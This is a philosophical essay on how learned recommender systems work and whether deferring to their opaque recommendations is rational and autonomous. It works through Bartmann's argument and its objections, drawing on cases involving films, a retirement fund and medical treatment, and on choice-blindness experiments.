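# Opaque machine-learning recommenders and the rationality of deferring to them

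## How learned recommenders work and why their reasons are hard to see

A recommender selects and ranks options for a person. Streaming services use recommenders to fill the home screen, shops use them to suggest the next purchase, and social media platforms use them to order the feed. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, start the technology's history with Tapestry, a 1992 email filter that used other readers' opinions of a message, and GroupLens, which automated the same idea for news in 1994. A patient person could have worked through the rules of those early systems by hand. Large services now use rules that a computer has learned from records of behaviour. Such a rule consists of numbers, in some cases more than a billion, and neither customers nor engineers can read it as a list of reasons.

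People follow the recommendations anyway, and philosophers disagree about whether that is rational. Some hold that a person cannot use an unexplained recommendation in her reasoning, so she cannot make sense of her own choice when she follows it. Others reply that a good track record is reason enough to follow a system, however it works inside. Still others think the danger is unthinking habit, which could do as much harm even if everyone understood the system.

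How much the answer matters depends on the stakes, which vary across three invented cases. In the film case, a streaming service puts a film at the top of a viewer's screen and she watches it. A bad pick wastes an evening at most, and she knows within half an hour. In the fund case, an app picks a savings fund for a man saving for retirement. He will not learn for decades how the fund turned out, and even then luck will make it hard to tell whether the pick was good. In the treatment case, a clinical system suggests a therapy for a patient, and her doctor must decide whether to follow the suggestion without seeing how the system arrived at it. The harm from a mistake may be permanent, and nobody will ever see how the patient would have fared on the alternative.

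### Content, neighbours and vectors

In Castells and Jannach's formulation, a recommender needs a function that assigns a number to every user-item pair. It then shows each user the item with the highest number, or the top ten. Recommendation methods differ in how they obtain this function.

Content-based filtering bases its recommendations on the properties of the items. If a viewer has watched four heist films, the system looks for a fifth by comparing the genre, cast or synopsis of other films with those of her earlier choices. The rationale for such a recommendation (the features of the option it is based on and the standard the system applies to them) is fairly easy to see.

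Collaborative filtering can work without the items' properties. It starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty, because no user has seen most of the films, and the task is to fill the gaps. An early method, still in use, finds the users whose past ratings most resemble a given user's and averages their ratings of the item, giving more weight to closer matches. The calculation is the same for any kind of item. Collaborative filtering fails for a new film that nobody has rated and for a new user who has rated nothing, which is one reason services usually combine the two approaches. Services also rely less on ratings than they once did, because clicks, viewings and purchases are easier to collect, though Castells and Jannach warn that a purchase does not prove that the buyer liked the item.

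Averaging over neighbours still leaves something to read, since an engineer can list the people whose ratings tipped the balance. Matrix factorisation, which overtook it in the mid-2000s, leaves much less. This method gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, a vector. To get a score, the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, an operation that mathematicians call the dot product. Engineers decide how many numbers each vector has, but not what the numbers stand for. The training procedure finds the values, by searching for the vectors that make this quantity as small as possible:

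Σ (r(u,i) − pᵤ·qᵢ)² + λ(‖p‖ + ‖q‖)

Here r(u,i) is the rating that user u gave to item i, and pᵤ and qᵢ are their vectors. The first part measures how far the dot products are from the recorded ratings. The second penalises large values in the vectors, so that the model does not just memorise its data.

### A worked example

Take vectors with two entries. A viewer has the vector (1.2, −0.4), film A has (0.9, 0.5) and film B has (0.7, −0.8). The scores are:

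- Film A: 1.2 × 0.9 + (−0.4) × 0.5 = 1.08 − 0.20 = 0.88
- Film B: 1.2 × 0.7 + (−0.4) × (−0.8) = 0.84 + 0.32 = 1.16

B scores higher, so the service shows B. Suppose an engineer notices that films with a low second entry tend to be slow and melancholy. The second entry contributes more to B's score than to A's (0.32 against −0.20), while the first contributes more to A's. The engineer might conclude that the viewer got B because she likes slow and melancholy films.

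Rotating every vector by 90 degrees changes (x, y) to (−y, x). The viewer's vector becomes (0.4, 1.2), film A's (−0.5, 0.9) and film B's (0.8, 0.7). Film A still scores 0.88 and film B 1.16, so nothing that the viewer or the service could observe has changed, yet B's lead now comes from the first entry. This rotation only swaps the two axes, but a 45-degree rotation also preserves the scores, and it splits each score differently between the two entries.

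| Turn of all vectors | Film A, first and second entry | Film B, first and second entry | Scores of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 − 0.20 | 0.84 + 0.32 | 0.88 and 1.16 |
| 90 degrees | −0.20 + 1.08 | 0.32 + 0.84 | 0.88 and 1.16 |
| 45 degrees | 0.32 + 0.56 | 1.20 − 0.04 | 0.88 and 1.16 |

In the first row both entries add to B's score, while in the last row one adds to it and the other subtracts a little. The training data don't determine which version is right. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) state in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that if a set of user and item vectors solves the training problem, applying the same rotation to all of them gives an equally good solution, under both of the training objectives they examine. The axes therefore have no fixed meaning, and there may be no named feature of B that is "the reason" the service showed it.

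Parts of a learned model can still be interpreted despite this. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, say that a learned dimension may track something like quirkiness or depth of character development, though it may also be "completely uninterpretable". If a direction tracks quirkiness, it still does so after a rotation, although it may no longer lie along an axis. Rotation also preserves the distances and angles between vectors, so the remark that B lies close to films the viewer has finished does not depend on the choice of axes. *Modeling Bipartite Dynamic Networks* (2026), a statistical paper on a related factor model, sensibly bases its interpretation on quantities that rotation does not change.

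Even closeness must be interpreted carefully. Steck and colleagues show that one of the two objectives lets engineers stretch an axis for the users and shrink it for the items by the same factor without changing the scores. This rescaling can change the angle between two films, a popular measure of their similarity, almost arbitrarily. In one special case they work out, each film is similar only to itself by this measure.

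### Stages, targets and language models

A service with millions of items cannot run its best model on all of them at every visit, so it uses a fast method to fetch candidates and then ranks them with a model that needs more computation. Brown's *Recommended Selves* (2026), following Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, describes a social media platform that narrows its items to about 500 candidates per user. The platform removes items that break its rules before it fetches candidates, and after ranking them it may reorder the list so that one author does not fill the screen. X's feed works in much the same way. ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post*, a newsletter article for engineers, explains that X fetches candidates by dot product, as in the worked example, before a larger neural network estimates how likely the user is to engage with each post.

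The meaning of the ranking number depends on what the engineers trained the model to predict. Models once mostly predicted ratings, but now they often predict engagement, which is measured behaviour such as clicks and viewing time. Brown reproduces a simplified scoring formula in which the predicted probabilities of a "like", a comment and a share have weights of 1, 3 and 10, and the probability that an item is clickbait has a weight of −10. People chose those weights, and anyone who sees the formula can dispute them. But the probabilities come from a learned model, so a recommender can be fully legible in one part and opaque in another.

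*Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya, 2026) describes a Netflix model trained to predict what subscribers will do from what they have done. The training target gives each title watched later a weight that halves with every hour between the prediction and the viewing. The weight can also reflect watch time, completion, freshness or diversity. This target leaves open whether a viewer's behaviour shows what she herself would want from the service.

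The Netflix model also shows how far recommenders have adopted methods from language modelling. It treats a viewing history like a sentence and predicts how it continues, but the two trillion units of data in each training cycle are records of behaviour, not text. Meta (2025) describes its advertising model GEM in similar terms and calls it the largest of its kind in the industry.

YouTube now has a recommender in production that is built from a language model. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, start with a model already trained on ordinary text and add a vocabulary that gives each video a short code. They train it further on an even mix of viewing histories and video descriptions, and then on videos that users clicked, favouring clicks that score well on a hand-written reward formula. Given a user's history, the finished model generates the codes of videos the user may watch next,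 and these become the candidates. *PLUM* also reports that most industrial recommenders still rely on huge tables of learned vectors, so the worked example is still current.

Ranking is changing in the same direction. *360Brew* (Sanjabi and Firooz, 2025) presents a LinkedIn model with the architecture of a language model, meant for a field in which a single service may run thousands of separate predictive models. Users can also now converse with some recommenders. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) lists explanation and conversation among the uses of language models in recommendation, and *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shift from systems that score relevance to assistants that use natural language. The saver in the fund case could ask such an assistant why it picked this fund and get a fluent paragraph in reply.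 But that paragraph is another output of the model, and its fluency is no evidence that it gives the actual cause of the pick.

### Why nobody can read the rule

The exact symmetry in the worked example holds in factor models because their scores depend on the vectors only through their dot product. A deep network sends the vectors through many layers that treat the coordinates differently, so rotating the vectors without adjusting the next layer would change the scores. Deep networks do have a looser version of the problem. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) argues that some changes of coordinates preserve all the information in a network's internal representation but alter the similarities that analysts calculate from it.

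In deep networks, the main obstacles are that the effect of any one input depends on many others, that there are far too many parameters to inspect, and that the groupings a prediction relies on need not match any category people use. Brown takes an example from Milano, Taddeo and Floridi in which a user's age or gender may affect a recommendation less than a recent purchase of a novelty sweater. Engineers did not write a rule about sweaters and would not think to look for one.

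A system is opaque when the people concerned cannot find out why it produced a given output. In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. A company may keep its system secret, the user may lack the expertise to understand what the company discloses, or the system may be so complex that even experts with full access cannot understand it.

X's release of its feed code illustrates how little reducing secrecy does about the other sources of opacity. The company published the code on 20 January 2026, as the trade publication PPC Land reported. Most users cannot read code, so little changed for them. Experts could read it, and they found that the system ranks posts by predicted engagement and does not use features designed by engineers. The code shows how the system learns and applies a rule, but the rule itself is in the learned weights. According to Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, a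 newsletter for machine-learning engineers, the January release left those weights out. In May, X (2026) added a version that outsiders can run from end to end. That is real progress on secrecy, but a researcher can run a network many times and still not know why it ranked one post above another.

In *Deep Opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks knowledge of the system. In shallow opacity, the people the system affects do not know what it does, though its analysts may. In standard black-box opacity, the analysts do not know either. In deep opacity, the analysts could not possibly know what the system might do. Secrecy or a lack of expertise is enough for shallow opacity, but the other two kinds require a system that even experts do not understand. The difference between black-box and deep opacity is large because better research can resolve only the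 first.

The viewer and the saver can hardly see these differences because neither can question the engineers. A rule that the company fully understands is as opaque to them as one that nobody understands. The doctor may be able to question the manufacturer, so it matters a good deal to her whether anyone there knows the answer.

### Deference and reasons

A person defers to a source when she follows it because it said so, without settling the question on its merits. People can act on a recommendation without deferring to it. Brown borrows the term "pure deference" from Casey Doyle for taking an output at face value instead of weighing it with the rest of one's evidence. In Doyle's example, a wristband infers its wearer's mood from his tone of voice, and he announces that he is angry on the basis of its reading. Brown contrasts him with people who notice a pattern in their feed, begin to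 wonder about themselves, and then look for the answer elsewhere. They do not defer to the feed, because it only prompts their question.

Deference can also be deliberate or automatised. It is deliberate when a person follows a source because they have decided, for reasons, to follow it on that kind of question. A saver who compares four apps, chooses one and from then on takes its picks defers deliberately. Deference is automatised when a person follows the source by habit, without considering whether to do so each time. An observer could not tell from a single tap on the screen which kind of deference it was.

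Philosophers distinguish the reason for which someone acts from a reason that counts in favour of the act. The saver buys the fund because the app picked it, so the app's choice is the reason for which he acts. The fund's low fees count in favour of buying it, whether or not he knows about them. If he instead buys it because he mistakenly believes the fees are low, he still acts for a reason, but the fees do not count in favour of buying.

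A recommender's output also has a cause, which is easy to confuse with the viewer's reason for watching or with a reason that would justify watching. Film B appeared because its score of 1.16 was higher than the other film's 0.88. The viewer never saw the scores, so she did not act on them, and a higher score does not make the film any better. At most it is evidence that people with her history tend to watch films like this one. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether such evidence can give her a reason to watch when she cannot see what it is based on.

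### Two families of theories of autonomy

Autonomy is governing one's choices by one's own ends and reasons. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, point out that the word can name either a right to have others respect one's choices or the conditions a person must meet to govern herself. A company that tries to trick its users may violate the right even if the trick fails and they still govern themselves. The question about deference mostly concerns the conditions, and theories of those conditions fall into two main families.

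According to theories of reflective endorsement, a person acts autonomously if she would endorse her motives on reflection. For Harry Frankfurt, this depends on whether she wants to be moved by the desires she acts on. Gary Watson looks to her value judgements instead, and Michael Bratman to her long-term plans. Brown gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather paint. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she does not endorse that desire. The origin of a motive matters little on this view, so a viewer who acquired her taste for melancholy films from the streaming service is autonomous as long as she endorses the taste. Critics find this too lenient, because a skilful manipulator could instil the endorsement along with the desire. Bonicalzi and colleagues add that the theory may imply that an addict is autonomous if he is willing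 to let his craving guide him.

Theories of reasons-responsiveness require that a person would act differently if the reasons were different. Bonicalzi and colleagues attribute versions to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza and to Susan Wolf, and describe the autonomous agent as someone who grasps the reasons that objectively bear on her choice. Sincerely endorsing one's motives is not enough if those motives badly fail to reflect these reasons. A rough test for the saver is whether he would leave the fund if it doubled its fees. Someone who simply follows the app will leave only if the app's pick changes, so he is no more responsive to reasons than the app is, unless he also monitors it. It is hard for these theories to say, without being arbitrary, which influences in a person's past destroy her responsiveness and which are just part of how anyone comes to act. Some philosophers, among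 them Alfred Mele and John Christman, require elements of both families of theories.

Neither family treats outside influence in itself as a loss of autonomy. Some writing on technology is quicker to do so. Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, takes two conditions from biomedical ethics, independence from controlling influences and the capacity for intentional action, and concludes that recommenders evidently deprive people of the first. This argument depends on the influence being controlling, and the paper, a short position piece, does little to show that an ordinary suggestion controls anyone. A friend's advice can also change what people do without controlling them. Bonicalzi and colleagues more plausibly say that a suggestion in line with a person's interests may help her respond to reasons, because it cuts an unmanageable range of options down to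 a few that she can think about.

Varshney's narrower point about medicine is stronger. Respect for autonomy includes a duty to give people the information they need to choose, and a doctor fails in that duty if she does not tell her patient that an AI system recommended the treatment. In the treatment case, a patient who trusts such a doctor would be following a system without knowing it exists.

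## The view that an unexplained recommendation makes the choice unintelligible

Marius Bartmann, a philosopher at the University of Bonn, argued in 2023 that a person can choose autonomously based on a recommendation only if she can identify its rationale. He accepts recommenders in general, since nobody could look through everything online and people want help narrowing the range, much as they want a car dealer to show them only the cars that might suit them. But he thinks a recommendation threatens the user's autonomy if she cannot discover the grounds for it, even when the company behind it means well.

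The dispute is about whether someone who follows an opaque recommender still makes an intelligible choice. A choice is intelligible when the person making it can say why she made it and can see that this reason counts in favor of it. Bartmann claims that someone who follows an opaque recommender loses this understanding of her own decision, in addition to not understanding the machine.

### Choosing by a standard

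Bartmann takes his account of choice from R. M. Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952). Hare thought that value judgements guide choices rather than state truths. Most philosophers now reject that theory, but Bartmann needs only Hare's description of how calling something good guides a choice, which does not depend on the theory.

According to Hare, people call things good or bad only where someone might have to choose between them. Hare's examples of the classes people choose from include cars, pictures, billiard cues and fish bait. To choose for a reason, instead of at random, a person needs a standard that specifies which features make a member of the class good. Hare calls these features good-making characteristics. They are descriptive facts, such as a car's speed or its stability on the road, and which of them count depends on the buyer's ends, values and preferences. Someone who is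 asked "Why do you call this a good car?" or "Why do you recommend it to me?" will mention facts of this kind.

Standards are also general. If a driver calls one car good because it is stable on the road, she can't call an equally stable car bad unless some other difference, such as poor energy efficiency, outweighs the stability. Hare says value judgements are "covertly universal", meaning that a verdict on one car commits the speaker to the same verdict on every car like it in the relevant respects.

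Bartmann notices that content-based filtering relies on the same idea. A viewer who liked four films for being heist films will probably like a fifth. A model built from learned vectors is also consistent in Hare's sense, since it always gives two films with the same vector the same score for a given viewer. But unlike a human standard, its score may not rest on any feature that anyone can name.

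### From the car dealer to the opaque recommender

Suppose a salesperson says, "Take this car, it's a good one." Bartmann points out that the buyer cannot make much use of this advice until he knows what standard the salesperson is applying. The car may be fast but wasteful, or fine for commuting but wrong for long journeys. It may be "good" only because of the commission the salesperson will earn. Even a recommendation made for excellent reasons can be wrong for a buyer with different goals. He therefore needs to know the reasons and be able to adopt them as his own.

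Bartmann applies the same thought to recommenders. Set out in steps, his argument is:

1. A person who chooses for a reason applies a standard, which names the features that make an option good.
2. A recommendation also rests on a standard, and a person can use the recommendation in her reasoning only if she knows that standard and can adopt it.
3. An opaque recommender hides its standard.
4. So she cannot use its recommendation in her reasoning.
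5. If she follows it anyway, she does not know the reason for her own decision.
6. A decision whose reason she does not know is alien to her. She cannot recognise it as her own, and it is not autonomous.

Bartmann thinks recommenders can threaten autonomy in two ways. A recommender may serve the wrong ends. A company can count every purchase as a success even if it manipulated the buyer, and every click even if the headline was misleading. Many social media platforms earn money from advertisers, so they have an incentive to put advertisers' interests before their users'. A well-meant system can also misread a user because it has too little data about her.

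The other threat concerns how people reach their decisions, and it remains even if the system serves the user's own ends. Bartmann illustrates it with a recipe recommender, an idea he takes from the computer scientists Jesse and Jannach and develops. The system detects that a user mostly picks unhealthy dishes and starts to highlight healthy ones. She cooks more of them and eventually feels much better, but she never learns how this came about.

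Bartmann still objects, relying on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how she makes them. The recipe system fits this definition if it works through the user's biases without her knowledge. Bartmann says she can no longer make sense of her choices because she does not know why the system favoured those dishes. If it gave her some indication of what it was doing, or let her adjust the setting herself, the manipulation would disappear and she would be nudging herself.

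The recipe case is persuasive, but it supports only part of the argument, because the hidden purpose is what troubles us. A viewer using a streaming service knows that the top row is meant to get her to watch something, but she doesn't know how the service chose those films. Under the definition from Susser and colleagues, that ignorance alone does not mean she is being manipulated. Bartmann accepts this and says that opacity alienates people from their choices even when nobody is exploiting a weakness. The six steps must then succeed without support from the recipe case.

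The cook's individual choices may also be intelligible. She may well be right that she made lentil soup on Tuesday because it looked good and she had lentils in the cupboard. Because the influence on her is hidden, she can't explain why her diet as a whole has changed. That is a real loss, but it doesn't establish step 5, the claim that she does not know her reason for each decision.

### How much of the standard must she know?

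Bartmann accepts a modest remedy in the recipe case. The cook learns that the system highlights certain dishes because they are healthy, but not how it classifies a dish as healthy or why it highlighted lentil soup rather than bean stew.

For films he asks for more. He thinks a caption such as "Because you watched X" is not enough, because it leaves open which feature of X mattered. It could have been the genre, the director, an actor or the filming location, and the difference matters to the viewer. He considers "Others who watched X also liked Y" worse, since it relies on the preferences of strangers, whose reasons the viewer does not know either. He wants the service to disclose the features its filter actually used.

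If "healthy" is enough for the cook, though, it is hard to see why "viewers with your history usually finish this film" could never be enough for the viewer. Both statements are coarse and leave out how the system works. One difference is that the cook can value the dish's healthiness for its own sake, while a prediction about viewers is at best a sign that the film has features the viewer would value. That distinction is fair, but the question then becomes whether signs of good features can be reasons, which Bartmann's argument was supposed to settle.

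The worked example of films A and B makes the difficulty worse, because there may be no named feature behind B's lead for the service to disclose. Step 3 assumes that the system has a standard and hides it, but a company using a factor model could disclose everything it has and still have no list of good-making characteristics to show. If step 2 requires such a list, people can never reason with these recommendations, however honest the company is.

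On a looser reading of step 2, the user would need to know only the system's target, meaning what the engineers trained it to predict and what else they let affect the ranking. Knowing this would address much of the car buyer's worry. He fears that the salesperson's "good" means "good for my commission", and he could rule that out without a full explanation of what makes a car good. Similarly, a saver who learns that his app ranks funds by the fees they pay to the app's owner knows what he most needs to know about the ranking, even if he doesn't understand the rest of the model.

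### The missing exchange of reasons

Bartmann draws on a 2021 paper in which Heinrichs and Knell explain why advice from a machine can feel strange. They start from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who held that calling someone a knower places her in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say, as well as describing her state of mind. Robert Brandom later developed the social side of this idea. On his account, someone who makes a claim commits herself to backing it up, and she entitles others to rely on it and to refer doubters back to her.

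In Heinrichs and Knell's example, Alice tells Bob that it will rain in the afternoon. Bob is sceptical, so she mentions the forecast and then a satellite picture of approaching clouds. Bob can now tell Carol that they should cancel the barbecue, and if Carol asks why, he can say that Alice told him it would rain. He is entitled to make his claim because Alice is prepared to defend hers.

A recommender that suggests a book seems to make the same kind of claim, and people treat its suggestion that way. Few would find it odd if a friend explained a purchase by saying that Amazon had recommended it. But a reader can ask a bookseller for more details, or come back later to discuss the book. Heinrichs and Knell say that doing this with a recommender is impossible and "feels weird". They conclude that recommenders have not really entered the space of reasons, because recommenders cannot commit themselves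 to anything. On their view, recommenders are sophisticated tools, and a person who repeats a recommender's output has to answer for it herself.

According to Heinrichs and Knell, a doctor should treat a diagnostic system's output as one piece of evidence, like a temperature reading or the heart sounds heard through a stethoscope. But she cannot check the output, and they say that if she has to rely on the system blindly, perhaps she should not count it as evidence at all. They mention in passing that statistics from the system's past use could support its validity. This is a large exception. Doctors rely on many laboratory tests whose chemistry they could not reconstruct, because someone has established how often the tests are right. If similar statistics exist for the diagnostic system, the doctor is not relying on it blindly, and she can cite them when the patient asks for a reason.

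Since 2021, it has become possible for users to question some recommenders in ordinary language. In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) argues that the complexity of deep networks does not disqualify AI systems from being rational agents. On this account, a system that can offer reasons and ask others for theirs may belong in the space of reasons. Fluent answers would not be enough for Heinrichs and Knell, who distinguish conversation from an exchange of reasons, which requires that the speaker be able to bind herself to what she says.

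The saver can have a reason to buy his fund before philosophers settle this. Suppose he asks an assistant why it picked the fund and it replies that the fees are low. If he checks and they are low, he has a reason to buy, even if the fees played no part in the pick and the assistant cannot commit itself to anything. But he still does not know whether a payment from the fund's owner moved it up the list. For that he needs a faithful explanation, one that identifies what actually produced the output. Whether systems can supply one is a separate question. Step 2 conflates the facts about the fund that he needs to judge whether it is good with the facts about the system that he needs to judge whether to trust its picks.

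### "It has served me well"

A viewer who has followed a service's picks for a year can answer Bartmann. If a friend asks why she is watching film B, she can say that she has usually enjoyed what the service put at the top. She understands this reason, and it is why she chose the film.

A defender of Bartmann could reply that the viewer has explained why she followed the service but can't say what is good about film B. On this view, her decision to use the service is intelligible, but her choice of film B over the others is not, because nothing she knows about the film gives her a reason to choose it.

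Everyday choices suggest that this view is too strict. A woman books a table at a restaurant because a friend who shares her taste loved it, though she knows nothing about the menu. It would be bizarre to tell her that she cannot recognise the booking as her own decision, since she knows why she made it and her reason is sensible.

Hare's account can accommodate her, because she is applying a standard to sources of advice. The features that make a source good include how often it has been right, how close its taste is to hers, and whether it gains anything by misleading her. Her standard is general, because if she trusts this friend on these grounds, she ought to trust any other friend who meets them equally well. So step 5 does not follow from her ignorance of the reason behind the recommendation, because she can still know the reason behind her decision.

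Bartmann could make a weaker claim, that knowing the features gives the viewer control. If the viewer knew that the service had picked B because it is slow and melancholy, she could turn it down on an evening when she wanted to laugh. With only her past experience to go on, she finds out that it was the wrong film after she has started it. This is a real advantage, especially when mistakes are serious or slow to appear. But catching errors is different from making a choice intelligible, since a person can fully understand a choice that turns out badly.

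In the fund case, the saver cannot yet say "it has served me well", because the result is still decades away. If he says it anyway, his choice is intelligible but poorly supported. Bartmann's argument treats unintelligibility and poor support as one defect. A viewer's understanding of her own motive does not settle how good a reason a track record provides, or whether that record should lead her to pre-empt her own judgement by putting the source's verdict in its place.

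### Looking at the book oneself

Bartmann raises another objection himself. A reader can read the first few pages of a recommended book. If she buys it because those pages are good, it hardly matters how she found it. She is not deferring, since she has judged the book on its merits. The case also counts against step 2 as it stands, because an unexplained recommendation has played a part in her reasoning, as a suggestion about where to look.

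Bartmann's answer relies on the difference between a recommendation and a nudge. A nudge, in the sense popularized by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, changes how options are presented without removing any. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level still sells cake. A recommender, however, determines which options a person sees. Search engines technically offer everything, but most people look only at the first few pages of results, so the ranking effectively determines what is available. If the recommender had used different principles of selection, the reader would have had other books to inspect. Her careful reading explains why she chose this book out of ten but not why she had these ten, so Bartmann thinks she has only moved the opacity to an earlier step.

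Bookshops also preselect without explanation. A shop stocks a small part of what publishers have in print, and its buyers choose on grounds that customers rarely hear about, such as expected sales, the publisher's discount and shelf space. Customers inspect the stock and buy some of it. If unexplained preselection makes a choice alien, then most bookshop purchases and restaurant meals are alien too. Anyone who finds this absurd has to explain how the recommender is different.

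A bookshop differs from a personalised recommender in some ways. A customer can ask the bookseller questions, although she will mostly ask about the books and seldom about the stocking policy. More importantly, the shelves are the same for everyone, so customers can compare notes and a critic can complain in public that the shop has no poetry. A personalised list may be visible to only one person, who can't easily find out what it leaves out. Bartmann mentions that even a user's location changes her search results. It is also easier to see that a shop is small than that a feed is.

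But these differences concern whether people can discover the selection and get around it, not whether they know the standard behind it. If they make bookshops acceptable, then a streaming service with a complete catalogue and a good search function could be acceptable too, however opaque its ranking. Bartmann is right that preselection affects autonomy, because a person with a badly chosen set of options is less able to pursue her ends. But the problem there is the range of her options, and she may understand her choice within that range very well. Nobody assembles all her own options or can fully explain them, since even a reader's starting point has always depended on which books her parents kept in the house and which foreign novels someone translated.

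How far inspection can replace an explanation depends on what can be inspected. The viewer can watch a trailer, and the saver can compare fees but not future returns. The doctor can read the clinical trials of the suggested therapy and is trained to judge them. But the system may have picked the therapy because of a combination of facts about this patient that no trial examined, in which case she cannot tell from the trials whether the system has found something new or made a mistake.

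### Can a place in the list be a reason?

Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* that a well-designed nudge presents a reason to a psychological mechanism whose job is to respond to reasons of that kind. For example, an option is often the default because most people find it good enough or because experts chose it, so a person who leaves it alone is responding to evidence, even if she never puts the thought into words. Levy therefore rejects the assumption, shared by critics of nudging and many of its defenders, that nudges bypass people's reasoning. Those defenders say only that such influence is unavoidable, so it might as well do some good.

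Levy writes about nudges, but the idea also applies to ranked lists. If films near the top tend to suit the viewer better than those lower down, a film's position is evidence of how well it will suit her. She responds to that evidence when she takes the top film, even though she doesn't know which features produced the ranking. This contradicts step 2, the claim that she cannot use the recommendation until she knows its standard.

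However, a film's position attracts the viewer whether or not it is evidence that the film suits her. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, is sympathetic to Levy but questions his account of such cases. A tobacco advertisement can make it salient that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. As Parmer reads him, Levy would say that the mechanism misfires here but is still a reasoning mechanism. Parmer replies that we cannot judge this until we know more about such mechanisms than that they are fast, effortless and usually unconscious. Recommenders raise the same problem, since a film can be at the top because it suits the viewer or because someone paid for the place, and she may choose it just as readily either way.

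Parmer's own account starts from the rules of thumb that people use when they choose quickly. One is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. An employee who meets the apples before the cake may take an apple for this reason. Satisficing is often a good rule, and people can drop it when they see a better way to decide, so Parmer concludes that a person can reason well while someone is nudging her. But designers can predict that people will reason sensibly and set up the choice so that this reasoning leads to the designers' ends.

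A streaming service could put the films that cost it least at the top of its recommendations. A viewer who doesn't want to spend the evening scrolling takes the first one that looks good enough. Her choice is intelligible and her rule is reasonable, but the service has used both for a purpose she doesn't share. She already understands her own reasons, so more insight into them would not protect her. Bartmann recognizes that recommenders can serve the wrong ends, but this case suggests that conflicts of interest can harm users without making their choices unintelligible.

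### People are opaque too

If a choice is alien to its maker whenever she does not know what produced it, then many choices made without machines may be alien too, because people may often be wrong about what moved them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed psychological evidence and proposed that people may have little or no direct introspective access to their higher mental processes. Subjects were sometimes unaware of a stimulus that had influenced them, and sometimes unaware that they had responded. In other cases they knew of both but did not realise that the stimulus had affected the response. Critics objected that the proposal never defined these processes and that some of the supporting studies used the wrong statistical tests. A reanalysis of one of these studies found that its subjects did have some access to their mental processes. The sweeping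 claim is therefore doubtful, but a narrower version has striking support.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three trials he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph, so participants were explaining a choice they had not made.

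Participants detected 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Including every swap they later claimed to have spotted, the figure was at most 26 per cent. Different participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at the faces. Unlimited time helped somewhat, but those who had it still caught no more than 27 per cent of the swaps as they happened, even when the two faces were dissimilar. The similarity of the faces made no significant difference.

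Participants also explained the swapped choices much as they explained their real ones. Independent raters found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain the explanations were. Some people cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen the blonde woman, so their explanations cannot have described the original choice. Others mentioned something true only of the face they had picked, such as a smile when the photograph in their hand showed a solemn woman, so people sometimes still gave their original reason. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

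The effect also occurs when people choose by taste or smell. In a later experiment, the same laboratory switched samples of two consumer goods after participants had chosen between them, and participants detected no more than a third of the switches. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) moved the face task to a computer and gave 80 participants a button for saying that they actually preferred the other face. The button should have made it easy to object, but participants still accepted 77 per cent of the swapped outcomes.

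Vogel and colleagues then made the cursor swerve to the wrong position but displayed the face the participant had wanted. Participants rejected that face in 59 per cent of these trials. When they chose between the same faces again, they were less likely to pick the one they had first preferred, apparently because they held a false belief about their earlier choice.

These results are a problem for Bartmann. If a choice is intelligible only when the person making it knows what really moved her, many everyday choices may be unintelligible, not only those that rely on opaque recommenders. If a sincere account is enough, the viewer who says that the service usually suits her has made an intelligible choice. Bartmann can reply that people judge faces quickly, with little at stake and few standards they could put into words, whereas someone who compares cars for a week knows much more about her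 reasons. That is plausible, and the experiments do not test such deliberate choices. They also do not show that people had no reasons for their original choices. And an ideal can be right even if people often fall short of it. But a requirement that people fail to meet so often looks more like an ideal of self-knowledge than a minimum condition for a choice to be one's own.

Choice blindness is also a problem for Bartmann's critics. They hold that a reader who inspects a recommended book is safe because she judges it on its merits. But if people readily find merits in whatever they believe they have chosen, her inspection may be less independent than it feels. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments swapped people's choices and did not recommend anything. Still, it gives her a reason to set her own test before she opens the book, for instance by deciding what she is looking for.

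### A double standard for machines?

The same doubts also apply to human advisers' accounts of themselves. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making also has transparency problems. They worry that the public holds automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because it overestimates how transparent human decision-makers can be. This diagnosis has some psychological support. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues trace the special demand for transparent algorithms to people's mistaken belief that they understand how other humans decide.

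In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill restates and opposes an argument by Zerilli and his colleagues. Its premises are that opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones, and that if they are, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise looks weak. If two hospitals have equally high infection rates, the equality doesn't make either rate acceptable. Equal opacity might mean that we should ask more of human advisers, or improve whichever kind of adviser is easier to improve. The comparison establishes only that someone who is content to follow an inarticulate bookseller cannot reject a recommender solely because it is inarticulate.

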